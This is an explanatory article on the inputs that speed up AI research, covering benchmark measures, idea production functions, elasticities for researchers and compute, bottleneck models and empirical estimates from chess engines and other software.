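# What speeds up AI research: the evidence on education, skilled workers, openness, funding and attention

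## What counts as AI progress, and what is said to speed it up

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines able to do things that otherwise take human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. The leading systems today are large language models. Developers make them by running a training program on an enormous amount of text, which takes a lot of computing power, or compute. Researchers choose the data, model design and training method, and they usually test their choices in smaller experiments first. The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier labs.

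AI progress is the rate at which the best systems become more capable or need less compute to do the same things. An input is anything whose supply people claim will change that rate, such as researchers, money, schooling, shared data or publicity. Some of the people who listed these inputs hoped to speed AI up, and others hoped to slow it down. Both groups need to know how much each input matters, which has proved hard to find out.

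### Measures of progress

A benchmark is the plainest measure: a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the share that a model gets right. Most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years or even months, and outside that window good and bad models score alike. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by stitching 38 benchmarks together. They gave each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and fitted the formula

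score = σ(α(C − D))

to 1,324 results from 179 models. Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark climb. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. Since many models share at least some tests, the fit places all of them on one scale, including pairs that nobody ever ran on the same test.

Epoch AI, the research institute where most of those authors work, publishes a rescaled version built from 41 benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single number is a crude measure of everything a model can do, but benchmarks mostly rank models similarly. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and the figure was still 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. However, some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than their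 capability score predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, which Ho and colleagues take as weak evidence that labs aim at different targets. A lab that puts more people on programming may raise its programming scores without improving much on other benchmarks.

Something similar may have happened across the industry. In late 2024 labs began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of written steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of four measures: the capabilities index, an index of mathematics tests, and the evaluator METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. These three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and labs can use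 those checks to train models. The fourth measure, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. That result is weaker evidence than the others because the measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

AI also progresses when better methods let a model reach the same performance with less compute. This is called algorithmic progress, and it can be much faster than improvement in the best models' performance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on a broad multiple-choice exam to their training compute, release period and developer. It estimates that compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, and that better methods added little to the best score. Methods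 mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold.

The finding probably describes the older style of training better than what labs have done since, because the best model in the last part of the sample was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model. Epoch AI's index scores it 138, below the 143 of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier.

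The compute an advance saves also depends on the method it is compared with. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of two designs, the Transformer, which underlies most current language models, and the LSTM, which it displaced. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Progress measured against the LSTM therefore rises whenever compute budgets grow, even in years when nobody invents anything, while the same years may show no progress measured against an early Transformer. By their estimate, two changes whose benefits depend on scale in this way account for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023 (on a logarithmic scale). They extrapolated that figure from models thousands of times smaller than the ones people use.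 If it is even roughly right, higher spending on compute can be mistaken for better ideas in measures of progress.

Counts of papers and patents are the easiest measures to collect, but they are the least informative about the frontier. China leads in AI publications, share of citations and patent grants, according to Quartz's coverage of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The United States released more notable models in 2025, 50 to China's 30, and as of March 2026 the best American model was 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one. A policy could double a country's papers without changing its number of notable models or the gap between the best models. Economists also use paper counts as a proxy for research effort, so the same count can be treated as either an input to progress or a measure of it.

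### How the inputs connect

Researchers' working hours, compute for training and experiments, and data all contribute directly to AI progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown around 4.5-fold a year since 2010. It warns against projecting performance very far from growth in any one input, because each depends on the others.

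Everything else affects AI progress through those three. Money pays for researchers, chips and data, provided there are researchers to hire and chips for sale. Openness, meaning outsiders' free access to papers, data, code or trained models, lets researchers build on what others have found, so each hour of work produces more. Education supplies researchers, but slowly. Pupils affected by a reform of school mathematics may enter a laboratory ten years later, but most will do other work. Attention has a still less direct effect. News of a striking result leads students to choose the subject, investors to fund it and officials to create programmes for it.

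Economists measure the strength of a link in such a chain by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows a one percent change in an input. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten percent more researchers would produce about five percent more results. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use an elasticity of 0.67 for compute at a frontier lab, so one percent more compute, with the same staff, adds 0.67 percent to the lab's effective research effort. In the simplest version of their model, the elasticity for researchers is the remaining 0.33, so doubling the staff without adding compute would raise research effort by only about 26 percent. They inferred the 0.67 from their guess at compute's share of research spending, not from observed changes in research effort. That share equals the elasticity if markets are competitive.

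Elasticities multiply along a chain, so inputs several steps removed from research tend to look weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent more computer science graduates leads to 0.2 percent more AI researchers a decade later. If the elasticity of research effort with respect to researchers is one third, research effort rises by less than 0.07 percent. A remote input can still matter considerably if it is cheap to change or changes by a lot.

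Output has to be measured on a scale where one percent growth has a fixed meaning. This rules out the capability indices because their scales are arbitrary. GPT-5 scores about 2.6 on the original scale of Ho and colleagues and 150 on Epoch AI's rescaled version. Ho and Whitfill instead measure how efficiently a model turns training compute into performance.

An input can also raise the level of AI once without making it advance faster afterwards. In Ho and colleagues' data, capability rises by a fixed amount each time compute multiplies by a given factor. A single tenfold increase adds about 0.39 units on their scale, or about eight months of progress at the recent pace of 0.55 units a year. Steady progress therefore requires inputs that keep multiplying. Chess programs followed the same pattern. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, points out that their ratings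 rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing capacity and algorithm performance both grew exponentially.

Reasoning models seem to have brought both kinds of gain. Epoch AI found a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Policies are harder to classify. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, counts a grant that pays some researchers for a limited time as a temporary boost to research. It also counts bringing forward a policy that permanently enlarges the research workforce as a temporary boost, because the larger workforce would have come anyway.

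### Who has named which input, and why

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave an early list of factors that could bring closer the date when machines might surpass human intelligence. These included better hardware and algorithms, very large datasets, advances in psychology and neuroscience, and the commercial and strategic rewards for getting there first. They also included faster science in general, with more researchers in a richer world, better tools and easier ways to work together online. Muehlhauser and Salamon did not estimate how much any of these would contribute. Concerned about safety, they proposed "differential intellectual progress", which means putting work that reduces risk ahead of work that increases it.

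Brian Tomasik applied that idea to inputs that most people regard as plainly good in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He calls promoting education wholesale a "double-edged sword" because it speeds up technology as well as wisdom. He would rather promote philosophical and cross-disciplinary teaching, and at one point he concludes that these considerations slightly favour advising a cousin to study physics and philosophy over electrical engineering. Popular science also worries him because, while it informs the public, it draws people into fields whose discoveries may come faster than society can handle.

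Tomasik is less sure about economic growth. His argument for slower growth is that people need time to adapt to each level of technical power. If people in the Middle Ages had advanced rapidly to the verge of general AI, he argues, they would have had worse institutions and less understanding to guide them. But he also says that growth may bring trade, democracy and peace, and that a long wait might end in another cold war. He cites the researcher Carl Shulman's point that AI may be only loosely tied to the wider economy. Slower growth could even speed up AI if it led to wars and the wars led to an AI arms race. Growth affects AI so indirectly that even the direction of the effect is uncertain, and the essay contains no figures that could settle it.

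Governments pursue AI progress for national power and prosperity. China's State Council set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Officials try to speed up progress with the inputs a state can supply: training, research money, computing centres and public data. Quartz puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, against $12.4 billion in China, where government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000.

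People who plan for international limits on AI study the same inputs in order to restrain them. Compute is the obvious input to limit because inspectors can count chips, but any such limit becomes less effective as methods improve. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 needs only about 1,000 two years later if efficiency improves about threefold a year. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, or the agreement would have to address whatever drives the improvement in methods. Others have concentrated on a single input, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did with openness, and several surveys have asked AI researchers what drives their field.

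### Why correlation cannot settle it

All these inputs have grown at the same time. Max Roser's 2023 Our World in Data article, *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*, put corporate investment in AI in 2021 at about 30 times its level eight years earlier. AI publications had doubled in a decade, and conferences had become much larger. Roser concluded that since AI had come so far with few resources, it would advance further with more. But the same charts would also be consistent with money and people never having been what held AI back. Growth inside the labs has been faster since. Ho and Whitfill estimate that between 2022 and 2025 OpenAI's spending on compute multiplied by about 3.7 each year and its staff by about 2.3.

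Progress in AI also attracts money and talent. A model that impresses the public brings in investors and job applicants the following year, so funding and talent would rise along with AI's abilities even if neither contributed to the improvement. Cheaper chips can also increase all three at the same time.

Two attempts to divide the credit for progress between compute and better methods disagree. Mertens and colleagues find that growth in compute alone can account for the whole rise in the best score over the period they studied. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that better methods would have lifted the frontier by about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, which is more than half of the total rise. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the samples and tests differ and the second sample includes reasoning models. A deeper problem, which Ho and colleagues point out, is that compute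 and new methods rise so closely together that their effects are hard to separate. To get around this, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained by the same recipe. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta, and the resulting estimates of how fast methods cut the need for compute range from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

A natural experiment can help separate an input's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. It is an event outside researchers' control that changes the input for some people or fields but not others, so the two groups can be compared. Suppose a court ruling opens the data in one field and leaves a similar field's data closed. Over the next five years, the first field's output rises from 100 papers a year to 130, and the second's from 100 to 120. The closed field's growth suggests that 20 of the open field's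 30 extra papers a year would have appeared anyway, so the estimated effect of openness is 10 papers a year, not the 30 that a simple before-and-after comparison would give. This estimate depends on the assumption that the two fields would otherwise have grown by the same amount. It will also be wrong if researchers left the closed field for the open one, because some of the open field's gain would then be the closed field's loss.

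Few events of this kind have affected AI itself. Most of the evidence comes from other sciences, usually with papers or patents as the outcome, and how well it applies to a field where compute matters so much is a matter of judgement. Ho and Whitfill would prefer deliberate experiments, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group discovers. They concede that testing whether new methods still work at the largest scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

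## How economic models turn people, money and shared knowledge into progress

Economists who study long-run growth have worked on a closely related problem for decades. In many of their models, living standards rise because people produce new ideas. An idea production function gives the rate of new ideas from the researchers at work, their equipment and the existing stock of knowledge. A version for AI looks like this:

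dA/dt = θ · L^λ · C^γ · A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge. For AI it usually means software efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. dA/dt is the rate at which A increases. L is the number of researchers, and C is the compute they can use for experiments (in the benchmark formula earlier, C meant capability). θ is a constant for everything else that affects research productivity. The exponents λ, γ and φ are elasticities, so one percent more researchers raises the rate of new ideas by λ percent if nothing else changes.

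The equation describes only algorithmic progress. Developers can also improve a model by using more compute to train it, which accounts for most of the difference between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The gains from better algorithms and more compute multiply, so a lab that doubles its software's efficiency gets as much from its chips as if it had bought twice as many.

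If λ equals 1, twice as many researchers would find ideas twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1 because some teams will duplicate each other's work, and later recruits may be less able than a lab's first hires. Economists haven't agreed on a value for λ, and a few have considered values above 1, on the theory that researchers make each other more productive.

The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Old ideas help researchers find new ones, but researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, which leaves harder ones to find. φ is the net effect. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI labs have already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from their training data and correcting the balance between model size and quantity of data.

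If φ equals 1, as in Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, a constant number of researchers keeps A growing at a constant percentage rate forever. If φ is below 1, the same number of researchers produces a smaller percentage improvement each year, which is what economists mean when they say ideas are getting harder to find. Charles Jones proposed this change in 1995 because the number of American researchers had risen greatly while the economic growth rate had not.

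### Why steady progress takes ever more researchers

The best-known evidence that φ is below 1 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). It calculates research productivity by dividing a technology's yearly percentage improvement by the number of researchers working on it. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so a less able, lower-paid recruit counts for less.

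"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" presents computer chips as its clearest case of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady 35 percent a year. Over the same period the research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold, so each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much growth at the end as at the beginning. Even the paper's most conservative count of chip research gives an eightfold fall in productivity. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The paper also found declines for most crops and medical fields. In two areas of cancer research, however, productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, so a young field may go through a period when ideas get easier to find.

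A rapid fall in research productivity does not mean that a field is running out of ideas especially fast. Economists often write β for 1 − φ, the percentage by which research productivity falls when A rises by one percent. Bloom and colleagues put β at only 0.2 for chips and at 3.4 for the whole economy (φ is then 0.8 for chips and −2.4 for the economy). Chip research became less productive so quickly because the industry kept adding researchers and A grew so much. If λ is 1, as they assume, steady growth satisfies a simple rule:

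growth rate of A = growth rate of researchers ÷ β

For chips, research effort grew about 7 percent a year, and 7 divided by 0.2 gives the 35 percent that the industry achieved.

Some economists doubt that new ideas are getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues argue that economic growth is a poor measure of new ideas, since regulation or market structure may hold growth back while research goes well. They linked patents to data on every American company with employees and found that patents per dollar of research spending had risen since 1977. A one percent increase in a company's research spending came with about 0.26 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 0.48 percent more by the 2010s. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturers, also finds that research has become more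 effective, but that competitors make its results obsolete sooner.

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and unpatented ideas may have become harder to find. Their objection also has less force for chips, where Bloom and colleagues measured output by counting transistors. Software efficiency in AI is more like transistor density than national income in this respect. It seems reasonable to expect φ to be below 1 for AI, but we have to estimate its size from AI's own record.

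If φ is below 1, a one-time increase in researchers speeds up progress only for a while. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which simulates how AI investment and the wider economy affect each other, sets λ for researchers at 0.4, based on a study of a chess engine, and β for AI software at 0.32. Software efficiency initially doubles about once a year. With these values, the number of researchers would have to grow by about 75 percent every year to maintain that pace.

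If the number of researchers suddenly doubles on top of that growth, software at first improves 2^0.4, or 1.32, times as fast as it otherwise would. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so this advantage shrinks to 1.09 times after five years and 1.03 times after ten. Software ends up permanently about 2.4 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, a lead of roughly 15 months, and then improves no faster than before. This calculation leaves out the ceiling on software efficiency that GATE includes. If the workforce had instead stopped growing, the time software efficiency takes to double would have lengthened from one year to more than three within a decade.

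Bloom and colleagues suggest that duplication is worse when research expands suddenly than when it grows gradually. If so, λ is smaller for an emergency programme than for a slow expansion of the same size, and 1.32 could be too high for a workforce that suddenly doubles.

### Where each input enters

Education and migration work through L. Education adds researchers or makes them more skilled. Migration adds researchers to the destination country, but it raises the world total only if people do more or better research after moving. L is a crude measure because it treats a large enough group of ordinary researchers as equal to any exceptional one. Tadepalli points out that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and finds this implausible. If Tadepalli is right, the effect of a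 larger workforce depends on whether it includes people who can do the hardest parts of the work, which a headcount doesn't measure.

Openness works mainly through A. Any number of people can use an idea at the same time, unlike a chip or an hour of a researcher's time. But researchers can build only on published ideas and those their colleagues share, so the usable part of A differs from lab to lab. Publication makes that part larger for outsiders. It also reduces duplication, because people who know that an experiment has failed need not repeat it. Less duplication would appear in the equation as a higher λ or θ.

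The benefit of openness can't be calculated from φ, because φ combines the help that researchers get from old ideas with the growing difficulty of finding new ones, and openness changes only the help. With the φ of −2.4 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for the whole economy, the calculation would even suggest that access to more knowledge slows researchers down. Natural experiments can measure the effect of access more directly.

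Funding raises both L and C. Attention has no term of its own, so public excitement has no effect in the equation unless it changes people's work or spending. Estimating the effect of attention therefore means estimating how many people and how much money it brings in, and how much they contribute to progress.

### Why doubling the budget is not doubling the workforce

In GATE, a 1 percent increase in research spending yields about 0.35 percent more research labour, so doubling the budget raises research labour by only 27 percent. If the 0.35 held for large changes too, a lab would need about seven times the budget to double its research labour. GATE multiplies the 0.35 by the 0.4 elasticity for researchers to get an elasticity of 0.14 for money. Doubling the research budget therefore makes software improve about 1.10 times as fast (2^0.14), compared with 1.32 times for doubling the number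 of researchers.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain why extra spending yields so little extra research. When a field already spends heavily, spending more raises the price of what it buys, including researchers' time, and its next hire may be less productive than average. These effects should be weaker for a single small lab, which can hire from its competitors without changing the going wage, though those competitors then lose the researchers.

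The 0.14 is uncertain. GATE allows values from 0.0625 to 1, so doubling the budget could speed up software progress by 4 to 100 percent. (The paper's list of software settings gives 0.0625 as the default, but the explanation and calculations use 0.14, so the default and the minimum seem to be swapped in the list.) The figure is also based on how money affects research labour and doesn't separately account for the experiments that a larger budget would pay for.

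Money can also pay for larger training runs, which need no new discoveries. But expanding the world's supply of chips takes time, because new chip factories take around two years to build and bring into production. In GATE, compute therefore becomes much more expensive when buyers try to expand the total stock quickly. A single developer can outbid others for existing chips, but in a worldwide rush to invest, some of the money would go to higher prices.

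### When one input holds back the rest

The equation at the start of this section multiplies L^λ by C^γ, a form economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. In this form, one percent more researchers always increases research by a fixed percentage, however little compute they have.

When the two exponents, or weights, add up to 1, economists usually set them by each input's share of spending, as Ho and Whitfill did to get 0.33 for researchers at a frontier lab. The choice of industry can almost reverse the weights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.7 for mental work, because labour makes up about 70 percent of American research spending. With equipment fixed, doubling the number of researchers would raise research effort by 62 percent at a weight of 0.7, compared with 26 percent at 0.33. The lower weight is more relevant to frontier AI, where compute takes up so much of the budget.

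A large role for compute also affects growth in the long run, because an economy can accumulate computers much faster than it can raise and train people. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, model an economy that invests a fixed share of its output in equipment. Better ideas raise output, which pays for more equipment, which helps researchers to find more ideas. In the notation used here, long-run growth in A is

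(γ + λ) ÷ (1 − γ − φ) × population growth

If λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.5, knowledge grows 1.25 times as fast as the population when γ is 0.1, and 3.5 times as fast when γ is 0.3. So unlike a one-time increase in the number of researchers, a shift toward research that relies more heavily on equipment can permanently raise the growth rate. The formula applies to a whole economy in which all research makes this shift, so we can infer little from it about a single lab over the next few years.

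Cobb-Douglas may be too optimistic about adding one input alone. A lab with a million researchers and a single computer would presumably have most of them waiting for it. Economists allow for this with a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [w · C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, and F^λ replaces L^λ · C^γ in the idea production function. The weight w measures the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If researchers' wages rise by one percent relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimizes its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and when it is below 1, they are complements, so each is of limited use without the other. When σ is exactly 1, F becomes a Cobb-Douglas function.

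The table shows research effort relative to its starting level when the number of researchers grows and compute stays fixed. Both inputs have equal weight and start at 1.

| σ | Researchers × 2 | Researchers × 10 | Researchers × 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 (substitutes) | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none |

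When σ is 0.5, compute is a bottleneck, and adding researchers can at most double research effort. If λ is 0.4, this would speed up progress by at most 32 percent. But σ makes little difference when the number of researchers only doubles. A school reform or visa programme that adds a few percent to the workforce would have nearly the same immediate effect in all three rows. σ matters a great deal for very large changes, such as AI systems that do the work of a hundred times as many researchers.

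The limit varies widely even among complements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes an example where σ is about 0.83. With equal weights, the limit would then be 32 times the starting level, compared with 2 times when σ is 0.5. A bottleneck can therefore exist in principle but be too distant to affect any realistic policy.

The kind of compute that is scarce also matters. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. If a lab triples both its research compute and the size of its largest training run, it can still run only as many of these experiments as before. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ for AI labs are above 1 or below 1 depending on whether they measure raw compute or the number of these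 large experiments.

Bottlenecks can also arise within researchers' work. Tadepalli divides AI research into many complementary tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can. If AI could do half of the tasks and had unlimited compute, Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 between tasks implies that research output could rise to at most about six times what the human researchers would manage alone, because they would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be more than 360 times. By this reasoning, automating the last tasks would raise output much more than automating the first ones.

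These parameters also determine whether AI progress could speed itself up. Whitfill and Wu suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed. Better software then lets a lab run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. If labour and compute are substitutes, progress keeps accelerating when φ + λ is above 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, λ is multiplied by labour's weight before it is added to φ, and the sum must still be above 1. If the inputs are complements, φ alone must exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. GATE's values give φ + λ = 1.08, just above the threshold for substitutes. In the Cobb-Douglas case with a labour weight of 0.7, the sum is 0.96, and progress would slow down.

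### Where the numbers have to come from

Nobody can derive λ, φ or σ from first principles. The equations above are compatible with researchers mattering enormously or hardly at all, and small differences in the exponents can turn acceleration into slowdown. The theory is mainly useful for identifying which numbers to measure and showing how a change in one input should affect the others.

Research effort and its results are hard to measure even with good records. Erdil and colleagues note that it is often unclear whose work to count. Progress in chess programs might depend on the few people who write the best ones or on everyone who studies game-playing software, and when a field is young the small group can grow far faster than the large one. Faster computers may also explain some of the progress. The results are no easier to define, since analysts usually have to infer efficiency from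 a model of their own.

Erdil and colleagues suggest that before anyone relies on a measure of research input, it should at least predict progress better than an equation with λ set to zero, in which that input has no effect. They report that often none of the available measures passes this test.

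## Statistical estimates from AI's own record

To estimate the exponents from AI's history, researchers need records of inputs and progress, and inputs that moved separately often enough to tell their effects apart. Several parts of the field have rough records, but inputs that moved separately are much rarer, so many published elasticities depend heavily on assumptions.

### Fifty years of computers and computer scientists

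The longest series start in 1970 and come from *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025). Douglas and Verstyuk measured compute as the estimated combined speed of all privately owned computers in the United States. They divided official investment figures by the price of computing power, added up the results and subtracted equipment as it wore out. They measured labour as the number of Americans recorded in the census as computer systems analysts or computer scientists. Both measures include far more than AI, which is not a problem if AI's share of each stayed constant.

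They measured output by AI papers, AI patents, chess program ratings, results on one language test and one image-recognition test, and an index they built themselves. The index draws on 8,858 pairs of a task and a dataset, such as translation tested on a particular collection of English and German sentences. It rises when researchers beat earlier results or introduce new tests, and it gives more weight to tests with more entries. More people entering the field could therefore raise the index even if the best systems improved no faster. Only 1,106 of the pairs had ten or more entries.

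Douglas and Verstyuk connect inputs and output with this equation:

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

Y is output, K is compute, L is labour and A is research productivity, not the stock of knowledge. A is assumed to vary around a constant average. Compute doubled about every two years, while papers and patents doubled about every ten years. The exponent of 0.2 fits these rates because compute doubled about five times in ten years, and five doublings of K double K^0.2.

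They fitted only the average of A for each series and left the exponents fixed. The equation still accounts for 93 percent of the variation in patents, 88 percent in papers, 79 percent in chess ratings, 73 percent in their index, 71 percent in the language test and 66 percent in the image test. These are good fits for an equation with only one fitted value per series, although the language series has only nine observations. But any smooth curve with about the right slope would fit a steadily growing series, so the fits can't confirm that compute and labour contributed in these proportions.

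Douglas and Verstyuk set the labour weight of 0.8 equal to pay's share of value added in the American research-services industry, which was about 80 percent in 2017, rather than basing it on observations of what extra researchers did. Frontier labs spend very differently, and Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of 0.67 for them. With that weight, compute that doubles every two years would by itself double output every three years. That is much faster than the number of papers grew, but close to the growth of the benchmark index, which doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Weights from different industries would therefore fit different measures of progress.

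The ten-year doubling of papers is also a problem because growth in compute is enough to produce it without any growth in headcount, and headcount did grow. It grew faster than employment as a whole, although it slowed after 2000. If it grew 4 percent a year, to take an invented figure, output would double about every seven years and rise about 150-fold over five decades, instead of 32-fold. If papers doubled only every ten years, either research productivity fell or compute grew more slowly than the two-year doubling suggests. Consistent with this, papers and patents are mostly above the equation's predictions in the early years and below them in the last decade, as they would be if the predicted line were too steep.

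Benchmark results rose faster than the equation predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of computing has grown, noting that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. They also cite a finding that the compute used to train milestone models doubled every six months over those years. With an exponent of 0.2 on compute, that growth would double output every two and a half years with no extra researchers, so it could also account for the benchmark trend. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that AI needs more highly skilled researchers because labour's elasticity is so high, but their AI data provide no separate estimate of that elasticity.

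They also remark that the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell, don't look like outliers. But their data could hardly have shown otherwise, because the series have only one observation per decade before 2000. The winter they date to 1974–1980 falls between the observations for 1970 and 1980.

### Comparing models from the same year

Besiroglu and colleagues avoided much of the trouble with long trends by comparing models published in the same year. They used 96 models that sort photographs into categories and 40 that locate objects in pictures, all from 2012 to 2021. For each model, they measured the improvement over the baseline models in other papers of the time. They converted accuracy into odds, so a rise from 80 to 90 percent counts as a rise from 4:1 to 9:1.

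Besiroglu and colleagues measured compute as the amount used to train each model. To measure the research team, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict a paper's citations and its journal's standing from its authors' records. The network compressed its information about the authors into one number, which served as the team's "human capital", a measure of research effort that accounts for skill.

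With both tasks combined, one percent more human capital was associated with about 0.28 to 0.30 percent faster progress, and one percent more compute with about 0.15 to 0.18 percent. If these elasticities are causal, doubling human capital would speed up progress by 21 to 23 percent, and doubling compute by 11 to 13 percent. For the tasks separately, the elasticity ranges from 0.25 to 0.35 for human capital and from 0.11 to 0.25 for compute. The results changed little when Besiroglu and colleagues removed a few models at random. They also estimated an elasticity of substitution close to 1, which supports the Cobb-Douglas form.

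This is better evidence than a fit to two rising trends, because the teams worked on the same problems at the same time with different resources. But they did not get those resources by chance. A company with more chips may also have better engineers or private data, and the estimated effect of chips would then include some of their contribution. The compute elasticity may also partly reflect the benefit of training larger models, which tend to score higher even without new ideas.

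The human capital score has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge, so we can't convert one percent of it into a number of hires. They also assume that everyone can use each year's advances by the following year, which was reasonable for computer vision at the time but is less so for labs that keep their methods secret.

### Chess engines and other software

Erdil and colleagues estimate the returns to research, r, which equals λ (the elasticity for research effort) divided by β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). If research effort permanently doubles, efficiency ends up 2^r times as high as it would have been. In the GATE example, r was 1.25, which is why the lasting gain was 2.4-fold.

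Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They had 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024, and a daily count of the tests its developers ran on proposed changes. They estimate λ at 0.39 and r at 0.83. Doubling the number of tests would therefore make Stockfish improve about 31 percent faster at first. An equation in which testing has no effect fits significantly worse (p = 0.004), though it predicts the last fifth of the record almost as well.

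A test is an experiment that uses computer time, so 0.39 could equally be an elasticity for compute. GATE's value of 0.4 for researchers seems to be based on this count of tests. If so, GATE's forecasts of what more researchers would achieve depend on data about tests rather than people. Developers may also test more when they have promising ideas, so cause and effect may run both ways.

Stockfish also shows the risk of a popular shortcut, which estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 percent a year and its testing 23 percent, so the shortcut gives 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. The shortcut works best when both series have grown steadily for a long time.

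Erdil and colleagues also studied four other kinds of software. SAT solvers search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits. The table gives central estimates, with 90 percent ranges in brackets. The ranges for Stockfish are calculated from its standard errors.

| Software | Measure of research effort | λ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
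| Stockfish | tests per day | 0.39 (0.26–0.52) | 0.83 (0.58–1.07) |
| Computer vision | authors of papers | 1.41 (0.29–6.02) | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | authors of papers | 1.48 (0.27–6.65) | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| SAT solvers | authors of papers | 2.14 (0.39–11.31) | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming | authors of papers | 1.26 (0.22–5.77) | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

For the last four, they had only an average rate of improvement for each field. For SAT solvers, they inferred even that from a paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. One number can't determine an equation with several unknowns, so they combined it with deliberately vague starting assumptions. These gave λ a 90 percent chance of being between about 0.08 and 12.7, and the data narrowed that range only modestly. In the resulting range for computer vision, doubling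 the number of researchers makes progress anywhere from 1.22 to 65 times as fast.

The estimates of r are more precise, but they have their own biases. Counting authors leaves out compute, so if researchers also had more compute each year, the gains from that compute are attributed to people and the estimate of r is too high. Ho and Whitfill later added an estimate for language models, using counts of papers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that their central estimates of r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest.

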